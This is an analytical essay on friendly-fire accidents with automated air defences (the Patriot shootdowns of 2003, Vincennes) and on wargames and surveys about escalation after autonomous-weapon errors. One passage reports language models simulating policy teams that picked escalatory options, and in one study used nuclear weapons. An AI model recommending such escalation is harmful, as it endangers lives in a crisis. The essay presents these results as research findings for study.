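Patriot batteries were deployed in Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. They had no general air-defence role, but their crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, a Royal Air Force Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 23:48 GMT on 22 March 2003 when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile. The operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

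The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to match the Tornado's descent towards its base. The aircraft's transponder should have corrected the error but did not respond. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that it had probably lost power, although it seemed to the airmen to be working normally. Parts of the battery's communications equipment were still on their way to the Gulf, so its newly trained operators could not check what they saw with anyone else. FlightGlobal called this "autonomous mode", meaning that the battery was working without its network, but a person still approved the shot.

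Britain and the United States published their conclusions on the same day in May 2004, with Britain putting more emphasis on the battery's failures and the United States on the jet's. Ivor Caplin (2004), a junior defence minister, told Parliament that the immediate cause was the battery's misidentification of the jet while following its self-defence rules, and that the jet's failed transponder had contributed. The British board also criticised the classification criteria, the self-defence rules, the firing doctrine and the training. According to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), Central Command's investigators attributed the misidentification to the jet's transponder and found no negligence by the battery's crew.

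Two more incidents followed within a fortnight. In the first, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed its radar with a missile, though nobody died. On 2 April a battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre 2016) reconstructs this accident. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the batteries on standby so that they could not fire automatically. One battery's screen then showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between radars. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready to prepare for an attack. He either did not know or had forgotten that it was set to fire automatically, and it launched a missile at once. Army investigators could not establish why the missile hit the Hornet, but it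 may have locked on to the nearest aircraft.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed the incidents and judged Patriot's defence against missiles a substantial success. It found three shortfalls behind the shootdowns. The identification system performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises. The air-defence systems in the theatre shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedures were also largely automatic, and operators were trained to trust the software. That approach suited heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the crews faced nine enemy missiles among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft.

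This ratio explains how a fairly accurate system can still be dangerous. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile. Over 41,000 flights it will give about four false warnings and nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its warnings will be false. An operator who trusts every warning will fire at friendly aircraft. Patriot's real record was similar. Two of its 11 firings were at friendly aircraft, a rate that Army investigators called unacceptable, although the aircraft lost were a tiny fraction of those that flew. The problem is worse in a crisis before any fighting has begun, when there may be no attackers at all and every warning will be false.

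### Who or what made the mistake

The distinction between human and machine error becomes less clear the more closely one examines either accident, although the two look like opposites at first. The Aegis system had the correct altitude, but its crew got it wrong. The Patriot system misclassified its target, and its crew believed the classification.

*Machine Failing* (Ding 2024) traces the Vincennes error back to the design of Aegis in the 1970s. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, wanted the display to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA did not include this, so controllers in combat had to work it out by comparing altitudes taken at different moments. In 1988 Crowe recommended examining a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the ship's large displays, which was close to what Jaffe had asked for.

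Ding also describes a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, in which the software may have caused the confusion more directly. A nearby American ship was tracking the same airliner under a different number, and Aegis may have merged the two tracks and dropped the number the Vincennes crew was using. It then gave the old number to an American aircraft that was landing on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. Anyone who asked for the altitude under the old number would have received an accurate figure for the landing aircraft, which was descending. This would explain why several people made the same mistake.

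The inquiry's medical advisers preferred a psychological explanation they called "scenario fulfilment", in which people who are sure that an attack has begun may reject data that do not fit. Other analysts have suggested that the crew mistook the falling range for the altitude. The inquiry never reconciled the reports of descent with the tapes. Depending on the explanation, the error lay in the crew's minds, the layout of the screen or the rule for numbering tracks.

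In the Patriot case it is just as hard to blame the software alone. Engineers chose its broad criteria, and the Army deployed the battery before its communications equipment had arrived and taught the operators to trust what they saw. Scharre quotes Army researchers who blamed automation bias, an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation". But the operators who fired on the Tornado had no reply from its transponder, no link to other units and about a minute to decide, so they probably had no evidence against the machine to ignore. Only an experiment can cleanly separate bias from ignorance, because the experimenter decides what the operator can see.

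Blame also depends on where investigators look. Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the official report on the Vincennes and none to RCA. He argues that officers who sit on such boards tend to avoid implicating senior procurement officials. A government that investigates an autonomous weapon's mistake during a crisis will also have to decide how far to look, and a rival government will notice if investigators stop early to protect senior officials.

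### Three explanations for accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal-accident theory from disasters such as the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal there led to the shutdown of two cooling pumps, while a repair tag hid the light that would have shown operators that a backup valve was closed. Perrow argued that such accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so parts interact in ways that nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, so one failure causes the next before anyone can step in.

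High-reliability theory is more hopeful. Its supporters point to organisations, such as the crews of US aircraft carriers, that run dangerous operations with few accidents. These organisations train constantly, learn from small failures and let experienced people on the spot depart from procedure when something looks wrong.

Ding thinks both theories start too late because they concentrate on systems already in service. He blames the "waterfall" method of buying software, in which the armed forces write down their requirements, a contractor builds the system, and its users test it only at the end, when the basic design is too expensive to change. Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the requirements for Aegis in a single meeting of a few hours. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile because a timing error had grown while the computer ran without a restart. The missile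 killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Technicians had already written a correction, but nobody had hurried to install it because they did not expect crews to leave the computer running for so long.

Ding's third case is a ship collision that involved no weapon. On 21 August 2017 the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near the Strait of Malacca, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier its captain had switched the steering system to a backup mode that let several stations take control. The crew lost track of which station controlled which propeller. The steering system had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and its designers had not consulted the Navy's specialists in how people use machines. The Navy at first blamed the crew and dismissed the ship's top officers.

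| Accident | Normal-accident theory | High-reliability theory | Software-development account |
|---|---|---|---|
| USS Vincennes | Aegis may have reassigned a track number in a way nobody foresaw | The crew had little experience of Aegis under stress | The display had no indicator of climb or descent |
| Patriot | Radars close together produced false missile tracks | Inexperienced operators relied too much on the software | Known identification faults stayed in the system |
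| USS McCain | Control of the two propellers could be split between stations in a crowded waterway | The crew was tired and poorly trained | Designers chose touch screens without consulting the Navy's specialists |

The explanations are compatible, and different ones fit different accidents best. The Hornet shootdown looks like a normal accident, because it required a false track, a forgotten setting and a missile that hit an aircraft nobody had aimed at. The Tornado shootdown fits Ding's account better, because operational tests had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The McCain case counts against one part of high-reliability theory, because the captain removed safeguards by departing from normal procedure. He had grown used to backup mode partly since he didn't understand some of the automatic functions.

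Ding's evidence does not show how much the waterfall method raises the risk of accidents. He chose three accidents and found the method behind each, but the armed forces bought many other systems the same way without such accidents. He contrasts these cases with an air-traffic planning tool that the US Air Force's own software unit developed with constant feedback from users. The tool worked well during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, and the unit repaired it within 12 hours when the number of flights overloaded it. But this example covers only one 17-day mission and involves scheduling software rather than a weapon.

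The high-reliability remedy is difficult to apply to autonomous weapons because it depends on experienced people who can see what is happening and act, and a weapon with the human out of the loop has no such people. *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), adds that safety always competes with other military aims. For example, a commander may prefer radio silence, which preserves surprise, to a link that would let an operator stop a malfunctioning weapon.

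Designers cannot prevent accidents simply by adding safeguards, because each one makes a system more complicated and can encourage its users to take risks. The Hornet was shot down after commanders had introduced a precaution, and its pilot would probably have survived if the operator had understood how standby and automatic fire worked together. UNIDIR is also cautious about teams of people and machines, because automation often leaves the operator with the harder job of working out what the machine is doing in time to correct it.

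### Copies of the same mistake

Scharre accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but he worries about how much damage it could do before anyone corrected it. He compares the American HARM, an anti-radar missile that a pilot fires at a known or likely target, with the Israeli Harpy, which searches for radars itself. HARM flies for about four and a half minutes and Harpy for more than two and a half hours. If both carried the same faulty targeting software, Harpy would have far more time and space to find a wrong target. A reusable drone with several missiles could go on attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

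The damage could also multiply across a fleet. Scharre argues that thousands of people are very unlikely to make the same mistake at the same moment, whereas machines running identical software share the same flaws. He gives the example of eight F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Testers had not found the fault, although the crossing was foreseeable. Scharre's source is a retired general's remark on television, but the case clearly illustrates the risk.

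A hypothetical example shows why this matters for escalation. Suppose that 50 of A's vessels are on patrol, and each has a 1 per cent chance of misjudging a particular manoeuvre and firing. The average number that fire is 0.5, whether crews or copies of one program make the judgement. If 50 crews judge independently, the chance that five or more vessels fire is less than one in 5,000. If 50 copies all react identically, there is a 1 per cent chance that all 50 fire at once. B's officers might accept that one shot was an accident, but they would find it much harder to believe that 50 were.

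Real fleets would fall between these extremes. Identical vessels in different positions receive different sensor data, so they would not always fail together. Crews share training and intelligence warnings, so their errors are not fully independent. On the Vincennes, four people believed that a climbing aircraft was descending.

The best-known exception to operators trusting automated warnings is Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer when a Soviet system warned of five American missiles on 26 September 1983. He reported a malfunction because he thought a real first strike would involve far more. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' alarm. Petrov's orders required him to pass the warning on, and another officer might have done so.

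Stock markets have produced a record of rival automated systems reacting to one another. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 per cent of its value within minutes. American regulators concluded that one program had made sales in 20 minutes that would normally take several hours, and that high-speed trading programs had reacted to it. Their explanation is disputed. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a trader in London with manipulating the market that day, and independent researchers have found several causes. If the charge is right, the trader may have helped cause the crash by exploiting how the programs behaved. A hostile government could try to exploit automated weapons in the same way.

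Regulators afterwards extended the use of "circuit breakers", which suspend trading when prices fall too quickly. These tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015, which shows that such episodes can become routine when somebody has the power to stop them. As Scharre also notes, no comparable authority can halt the fighting in a war.

### Why none of these accidents started a war

The Patriot batteries hit friendly aircraft, so Britain had no reason to think that the United States had attacked the Tornado deliberately, and the two governments could investigate together. The F-16 incident is more revealing, because the pilot did not know that the radar tracking him was American. He fired at what he took for an enemy, as B's captain might do in the strait. The incident ended there because both sides soon learned that they were on the same side.

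Iran and the United States were rivals, but their forces were already shooting at each other when the airliner took off, so the case cannot show whether a mistake could start the fighting. There was also no doubt about who had given the order, though Iran could still dispute the Americans' motives. Ding places the Vincennes inside Iranian territorial waters at the time, which weakens Crowe's argument that Iran was mainly to blame.

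This record is limited in other ways besides its small size. All the weapons were American and defensive, and the United States investigated most of the accidents itself. Much of the evidence is secret, including the full Defense Science Board report. Fatal accidents are also better documented than false alarms that crews dismissed, so we cannot estimate from these cases how often operators catch a machine's mistake.

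None of the reports of autonomous attacks in Libya and Ukraine establishes whether the weapon chose its own target, so none yet confirms a mistake by an autonomous weapon.

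## What wargames with officers and officials show

No government has yet had to respond to a confirmed mistake by a rival's autonomous weapon, so researchers have put officers and officials into invented crises and recorded their decisions. A wargame simulates a conflict in which people make decisions within rules and facts that the organisers set beforehand. Opposing teams may play each other, or one team may respond to a script. Armed forces use wargames to train staff and try out plans. Breaking Defense (2024) reports that CNAS used one to test proposed safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels.

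An ordinary wargame gives every player the same scenario, so nobody can tell which part of it led to the outcome. In a comparative wargame, several teams play the same scenario except for one feature, which the organiser varies at random. In *Game of Drones*, the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg (2019) likens this to a drug trial, in which one group of patients receives the medicine and another a placebo. A drug trial may have thousands of patients, but a comparative wargame usually has only a handful of teams because experienced players are hard to recruit.

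Even a small wargame produces a record of what the players said as well as what they chose. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argued in War on the Rocks in 2026 that a game played only once or twice is valuable partly for how its players reach their decisions.

### Autonomy settings as a signal

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, is a study of conventional crises from RAND, an American research institute. It included a wargame in which players could choose how autonomous their systems were. They used these settings to signal resolve and commitment during the conflict, much as Leys imagined the United States doing on the Korean border. The speed of the autonomous systems also led to inadvertent escalation in the game.

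RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment. The second conclusion is weak evidence against Leys's worry that South Korea would lose faith in an ally that replaced its soldiers with robotic sentries.

RAND calls the study exploratory and recommends games with other scenarios. One game can show that a chain of events is plausible, but not how often it would happen. RAND also did not run a comparison game in which similar players used only crewed ships and aircraft, so it cannot say whether they would have unintentionally escalated in the same way, but a little more slowly.

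### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In autumn 2017, Lin-Greenberg ran seven wargames at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Harvard to test whether officers respond differently to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft (*Wargame of Drones*, 2022). The 28 players had military experience, and half had worked in air defence or with drones. They played in teams of three to five that mixed senior and junior ranks. Each team acted as a planning cell at an American air operations centre and had 30 minutes to recommend a response to a senior commander.

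The scenario involved two fictional countries, Dakastan, an American ally, and its neighbour Katunia. A Katunian missile brought down an unarmed American reconnaissance aircraft over Dakastan, and the wreckage fell in Katunia. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was an MC-12 and that its crew of four had died.

| Aircraft lost | Main recommendation of each team |
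|---|---|
| Drone | Condemn the attack publicly and move reconnaissance flights further from the border |
| Drone | Condemn it at the United Nations, threaten sanctions, escort future drones with fighters |
| Drone | Protest through diplomats, raise the alert level, fly another reconnaissance mission |
| Drone | Fly a show of force near the disputed region |
| Crewed | Strike one missile site from friendly airspace and ask for the crew's remains |
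| Crewed | Strike military hangars and send troops to recover the remains |
| Crewed | Send troops to recover the remains and strike any forces in their way |

None of the four drone teams recommended strikes, but all three crewed-aircraft teams did. Lin-Greenberg says that so few teams rule out statistical inference, but a simple calculation gives some idea of how strong the result is. If the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes anyway, the chance that random assignment would put all three in the crewed group is 1 in 35. The last team in the table, however, planned to attack only forces that obstructed the recovery. If that does not count as retaliation, only two teams recommended strikes, and the chance that both would be in the crewed group rises to 1 in 7.

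To check the result, Lin-Greenberg surveyed 158 American officers using a similar scenario. They chose one of five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike on the missile site. On average, they chose milder responses after the loss of a drone than after the loss of a crewed aircraft. The difference remained when the crewed aircraft's pilot had been captured or rescued, so deaths do not fully explain it. The survey makes the basic finding much more convincing, although the officers answered alone and did not have to persuade anyone, as they would in a group.

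Lin-Greenberg calls his explanation remote-controlled restraint. He argues that when officers lose a machine, less is at stake, so they have less reason to weaken the enemy's forces. They are also less angry, and so less willing to take risks for revenge. The notes of the discussions support both ideas. Members of teams that had lost a drone joked about it, and one team agreed that "We are not going to war over a Predator." An Army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said, "The gloves are off." But most of the discussion in both groups was about preventing the next attack, not revenge.

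The drone teams worried more than he had predicted that doing nothing would make the United States look weak, and all of them took some action. The teams that had lost a crew chose targets that they thought would limit Katunian casualties.

Lin-Greenberg acknowledges that restraint has limits. A country that keeps losing drones may eventually hit back hard, and one with a small fleet may do so sooner. In a separate wargame, he found that a rival that expects a mild response may also shoot down more drones. That fits Leys's prediction of more frequent but less dangerous crises.

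### The Global Hawk and other real shootdowns

In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy Global Hawk, a large surveillance drone worth about $130 million. President Trump stressed that nobody had been in it and said that a crew "would have made a big, big difference". The United States responded with a cyberattack instead of a military strike. The Global Hawk cost more than seven times as much as the crewed MC-12 in the wargame, so price doesn't seem to have mattered much to the response. Still, this is one leader's public explanation of his own choice, and there is no way to know how he would have responded if a pilot had been on board.

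Lin-Greenberg's other cases also suggest that states respond less forcefully to losing a drone than to losing a crewed aircraft. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia took no visible action. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. The two incidents are unusually comparable because they involved the same countries and the same dispute, but Russia may also have reacted more strongly because the jet was the second aircraft it had lost to Turkey in two months. In 1969 North Korea shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft, killing 31 people, and the United States responded with a large military mobilisation.

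Human pilots on the ground flew all of these drones, and the other side shot the drones down on purpose. The cases therefore provide no direct evidence about attacks by machines.

### Not knowing what the rival's software does

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think-tank, ran two games in early 2023 to test whether knowledge of a rival's AI changes how people handle a crisis. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* says that earlier claims about AI and escalation rested on literature reviews and illustrative games rather than tests. In the CSIS games, 29 players with at least ten years' experience in national security acted for the fictional Green State, whose ally was in a maritime dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons.

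CSIS randomly assigned the players to two groups. One received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had such systems but not how it used them. Purple's moves followed a script and grew more violent whatever Green did. The first round was a crisis without fighting, and each player chose three responses from a menu of 24. In the second, Purple fired missiles at the ally's bases and killed four Green advisers. In the third, it attacked across the region, including Green's satellites and early-warning radars.

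CSIS found no statistically significant difference between the groups in five of the six comparisons it reports. They chose equally forceful responses on average in the first round and gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. The exception came in the third round, when players who did not know how Purple used AI chose a stronger conventional attack. They argued that it would stop the crisis from getting worse. Players who knew more preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out.

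CSIS takes the similarities as evidence that AI is not inherently escalatory, but the design cannot support that conclusion. Both groups faced a rival with AI, so the games could test the effect of what players knew about that AI but not the effect of AI itself. CSIS suggests adding a group whose rival has none. With only 14 or 15 players in each group, a test would also usually detect only a very large difference, such as three in ten players choosing strikes in one group and eight in ten in the other.

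The exception is weak evidence too. If knowledge made no difference and the six comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one being significant at the usual 5 per cent level would be about one in four. The result is plausible, since people often prepare for the worst when they lack information, but it needs to be replicated.

The players' comments are more useful for thinking about the strait. They wanted to send more surveillance aircraft to watch Purple, but feared that Purple's automated warning systems would mistake the flights for preparations for war, so they wanted direct contact with Purple's leaders at the same time. Some players also worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its algorithms working from old data. B would face this problem if it jammed the link to A's vessels to stop them, because the vessels might keep following their last orders.

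### Orders for an automated ship defence

The wargame closest to the strait scenario comes from Jacquelyn Schneider's wargaming programme at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) used it to compare 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with language models such as ChatGPT. The human teams played deputy cabinet officials advising the president on a crisis near Taiwan in 2026. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats are manoeuvring dangerously close to an American carrier group and have fired at a helicopter with light weapons. The American crews are overstretched, and their existing defences are too slow for the number of possible threats.

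In the scenario, the carrier group's commander asks permission to use a new AI system that links the defences of all the ships, tells friend from foe and chooses targets. The system is 25 to 30 per cent more effective in combat when it chooses targets and fires without a human, because it fires faster. Teams could recommend that the AI choose targets and fire, that it choose targets while a person fired, or that people do both. They could also recommend holding fire under various conditions. The president's stated priorities were, in order, to protect American lives, protect the ships and avoid escalation.

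Lamparth and colleagues randomly varied what they told teams about the weapon and its crew. Some teams learned that the weapon had judged threats correctly in 70 to 85 per cent of tests, others in 95 to 99 per cent. Some were told that the crew was well trained, others that it had only basic training. Neither difference had a statistically significant effect on what the experts recommended.

That is surprising, because the two levels of accuracy would have very different results in a long standoff. The scenario later mentions hundreds of incidents over three days. If there were 300, a system that was right 99 per cent of the time would misjudge three, and one that was right 70 per cent of the time would misjudge 90. Even the better system would make mistakes, as Patriot's record in Iraq suggests, but an official who wanted to limit the risk of killing a fisherman should care about the difference.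 The teams may have already decided how much to trust any such system, or the effect may have been real and 48 teams too few to detect it.

In the next part of the game, the president has authorised the system regardless of what the team advised. A destroyer connected to it opens fire on the militia boats and causes heavy casualties. The teams learn that the weapon did not perform as intended and have to recommend a response. Some teams, chosen at random, heard that China had condemned the attack but called for calm, and that its boats had withdrawn. The others heard that China had claimed the waters around Taiwan and that Xi Jinping had privately said the time was right to take the island. Unlike the earlier random difference, this difference in China's behaviour affected which actions the teams chose.

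Of the teams that chose aggressive orders before the accident, 94 per cent chose aggressive measures after it, compared with 65 per cent of the more cautious teams. This suggests that a team's general outlook persists after the accident, but the labels are crude. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that their classification is subjective. They count gathering foreign intelligence as aggressive, along with any order that lets the AI choose targets, even if a person fires.

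### The same game from the Chinese side

Schneider has since run the game with players on the Chinese side. In *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Vox, 2026), the journalist Joshua Keating describes playing it in Washington in autumn 2025 with congressional-style staffers and China specialists.

Keating's team played the vice-chairs of China's Central Military Commission and had to advise President Xi on a similar system, which had reached 95 per cent accuracy in tests but had never been used in combat. Every group, including Keating's, recommended using it with a human in the loop and kept to that decision however dangerous the crisis became. The system still malfunctioned a few days later and killed American troops.

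The reluctance to delegate is more informative than the malfunction. The malfunction was scripted, as it was in the earlier version of the game, so it cannot show how many accidents a human in the loop would prevent. It is plausible, though, since a person approved the Patriot shot that destroyed the Tornado.

The RAND players used autonomy settings to show resolve to an enemy during a conflict, while Keating's groups were advising a president on an untried weapon. The two results need not conflict, because a government could hold the view of Keating's groups in peacetime and adopt the RAND players' view once fighting had started.

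### When language models give the orders

Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) simulate teams in the American version of the game, running 80 games for each set-up. All three chose "hold fire unless fired upon" more often than the human teams did. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely than the human teams to let the AI choose targets while a person fired.

The models also differed from each other. GPT-3.5 recommended firing at nearby Chinese vessels in about 23 more games per hundred than GPT-4o, and fully automatic fire in about 18 more. Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 choose both options more often, although one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. When Lamparth and colleagues described every simulated player as a strict pacifist, and then as an aggressive sociopath, the models' choices did not change significantly.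 An officer who asked one of these models how a cautious staff would set the weapon could therefore get much the same answer as for a reckless staff.

All three models are now more than two years old, and newer ones may behave differently. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, point out that every run of a model shares its biases, so a thousand runs measure that one model precisely but don't reveal that it is biased. In a few games they ran, models found ways out of a border crisis, but used nuclear weapons after League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. They suspect that the instructions caused the escalation, but accept that they ran too few games to be sure.

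### Few players, mostly American

Lin-Greenberg's players and survey respondents were all connected with the American armed forces. Lamparth and colleagues recruited people of many nationalities but report a bias towards the American perspective, and CSIS says it would like more non-American players. Keating's "Chinese generals" were people who work on policy in Washington. These games can suggest how Americans imagine a Chinese commission would treat an automated weapon, but not how it actually would. A game with players from only one side also won't show the misreadings that lead to inadvertent escalation.

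Small samples also make the size of any effect uncertain. None of Lin-Greenberg's four drone teams ordered strikes, but there would be a 1 in 16 chance of that result even if half of all such teams would order them. His result is good evidence that officers treat drones differently from crewed aircraft, but poor evidence that they would almost never retaliate for a drone.

Players may also be bolder in a game than in a real crisis because nobody dies if they get it wrong. League and Dawson add that games give players a strong bias towards acting. In all three comparative designs, the opponent followed a script. Purple kept escalating even if Green held back, and the accident near Taiwan happened whatever the teams had advised. Escalation needs two sides that respond to each other, so these games can show how willing players are to take an escalatory step, but not whether such steps would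 lead to war.

### Losing a machine, delegating to one and being hit by one

Much of the apparent disagreement between the games arises because they are about different events. Lin-Greenberg's players had lost a machine and knew that the attack was no accident, so the probability p in the formula for the response threshold was close to 1. B's officers should then strike back if waiting would leave them any worse off than striking. The drone teams did not strike, presumably because they thought a war would be worse than losing a Predator. L, which compares waiting with striking back, is then negative, and no degree of certainty justifies a strike.

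The people who showed that restraint had half an hour to talk, and they might not have the same chance if machines were allowed to decide when to fire. Suppose B sinks one of A's uncrewed vessels because it expects a mild response. If A's other vessels have orders to fire when any of them is attacked, they may hit a crewed ship before A's officers can decide that the lost vessel wasn't worth a fight. RAND's finding about speed and Lin-Greenberg's finding about restraint would both be correct, and the outcome would depend on the orders A had given its vessels in advance.

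Being hit by a machine is a different case, because the victims may be people. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, which drew on a workshop and scenario exercises, concluded that escalation is driven by the choice of target, the physical damage and the casualties, not by whether a weapon uses AI. On that view, the sailors' deaths on B's frigate matter more than the software that caused them, and B's officers would react much like the teams that lost the crew of the MC-12.

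But those teams were responding to a deliberate attack, and B's officers might be more forgiving if they believed that A's vessel had malfunctioned. Lin-Greenberg's games did not include a mistake. The Taiwan Strait game did, but the players were in A's position, with their own weapon at fault. In none of the comparative games did officers decide how to respond after a rival's machine had killed their people by mistake. Researchers have so far studied that question mostly through surveys.

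## Surveys on who is blamed when a machine errs

*Algorithms and Influence* (Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg, 2022) reports two survey experiments, in which researchers vary one detail at random, as in a comparative wargame, but respondents only answer questions about an invented event. In one, American national security experts judged an accident in which a rival's weapon killed American troops. They saw the accident as more deserving of retaliation when the weapon was AI-enabled than when only human operators were involved. Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg conclude that security professionals are less forgiving of machines than of people who make similar mistakes.

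In the other experiment, the experts were less likely to take military action when AI, rather than people, had analysed the intelligence. AI therefore made them more cautious in this experiment but harsher in the first. Both reactions could occur on the same day in the strait. B's staff might use software to analyse the missile's track and correctly find that A's vessel misfired. If officers discount that finding because it came from a machine, it will do little to calm them.

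The result on accidents is evidence against Leys's suggestion that a malfunction leaves nobody to blame and so makes restraint easier. But Leys was writing about an ally looking for a way out of a war, whereas Horowitz and Lin-Greenberg's experts were judging the deaths of their own country's troops. A government that wants to avoid a war may still use the malfunction as a reason to hold back, even if its advisers think retaliation is deserved.

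The finding is also limited to AI-enabled weapons, which are not necessarily autonomous, because a person may still approve each shot. The difference between the two groups does not show that most experts in either group would have retaliated.

### Why a machine's accident might seem worse

Under the response threshold, the experts had no reason to strike back if they accepted that the deaths were accidental. Either they doubted that the deaths were accidental, or they cared about something besides the rival's intentions.

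The experts may have seen the use of the weapon as reckless, because somebody in A's government chose to let software decide, whereas a frightened gunner can make a mistake in any navy. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) provides some indirect support for this. Its three studies, with 628 participants in total, described harmful outcomes in driving, medicine and military decision-making to which a person and a machine had each contributed independently. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm more than whoever had kept to it, and the difference was much the same for people and machines. If security experts think the same way, a simple dislike of machines cannot explain their harsher judgement, and they must have thought the rival had broken an additional norm.

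In a Morning Consult poll of 1,976 American adults, published by the think-tank ITIF (2026), 79 per cent said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. For these people, a weapon that fires without approval breaks a rule even if it makes no mistake. However, the poll asked ordinary adults about a principle, and experts judging an accident may apply a different standard.

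*Algorithmic Aversion?* suggests that public opposition to autonomous weapons is weaker than polls imply. In this experiment, 999 American citizens read about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents and chose whether the commander should use a remotely controlled drone or an autonomous one. The five versions of the scenario differed mainly in the risk of hitting the wrong target and in who would be responsible for civilian deaths. Respondents generally opposed the autonomous drone, but support for it rose quickly when they learned that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Telling them that a commander would be responsible did not reduce their opposition.

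This fits the idea that people object to autonomous weapons partly because they expect the weapons to make more mistakes. B's officers might then be more lenient if they knew that A's vessels made fewer errors than human crews. But they would get those figures from A, just after one of its vessels had killed their sailors.

Another possible explanation is that people have less sympathy for a machine, because they can imagine being a tired and frightened officer on the other side's bridge but not being the vessel's software. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites psychological research showing that people tolerate human errors much better than machine errors. Meier and colleagues found results that point the other way, but they measured blame, and someone can blame two parties equally while forgiving only one.

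Punishment may matter too. A could court-martial a gunner to show B that it took the deaths seriously, but it cannot court-martial a program. Kneer and Christen (2023) discuss what the philosopher John Danaher called a retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible. B's public might then direct its anger at A as a country.

The experts may also have doubted that the event was an accident, since governments have often given that explanation and people who have heard it before may not believe it again. Crootof (2026) notes that the United States called its 2015 strike on an Afghan medical facility, which killed at least 42 people, a "tragic incident", and its 2021 strike on ten Afghan civilians a "tragic mistake". She expected similar language about an apparent American strike in March 2026 that killed at least 175 people at an Iranian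 elementary school. In the simulated nuclear crises of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models also attributed a rival's accident to the rival's character without considering a mechanical failure.

Doubt explains the experts' answers only if they found a machine's accident less believable than a human's. This is plausible, because a rival can easily blame software for a deliberate attack. But people may instead expect software to fail, and so more readily believe that an attack was accidental.

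Finally, the experts may have been thinking about further accidents. One gunner's panic is weak evidence about other crews, but a software fault in one of A's vessels may also be in the others. Destroying them could then look like a precaution, even to someone who felt no anger and believed A's apology.

Researchers could separate these explanations by adding one fact at a time to the description of the machine's accident and seeing whether the experts' harsher judgement disappeared.

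| Possible reason for the harsher judgement | Added fact that should weaken it |
|---|---|
| Using the weapon was reckless | Independent tests showed that it made fewer errors than crews |
| There is nobody to sympathise with or punish | The rival disciplines the officer who activated the weapon |
| It may not have been an accident | Neutral inspectors confirm the malfunction |
| It may happen again | The rival switches off every weapon with the same software |

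The answers would matter for policy. If fear of another accident drives the demand for retaliation, A can respond within minutes by ordering its fleet switched off. An investigation by neutral inspectors may take weeks.

### Blaming the operator, the machine or the government

Most studies of public opinion examine how people divide blame between an operator and a machine. *The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of Americans that varied how much a drone did by itself. The more autonomous the drone was, the less respondents blamed its operator for a mistake that killed civilians. Respondents also had less interpersonal trust in more autonomous systems, but their trust in the systems' reliability hardly changed.

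Kneer and Christen asked participants in the United States, Japan and Germany to consider a well-known philosophical example in which an autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Many were willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the people involved. Meier and colleagues also found that blaming one party, whether a person or a machine, reduced the blame on the other. In one experiment, however, people blamed a more sophisticated military robot more for a civilian's death but did not blame the people responsible for its safe operation any less.

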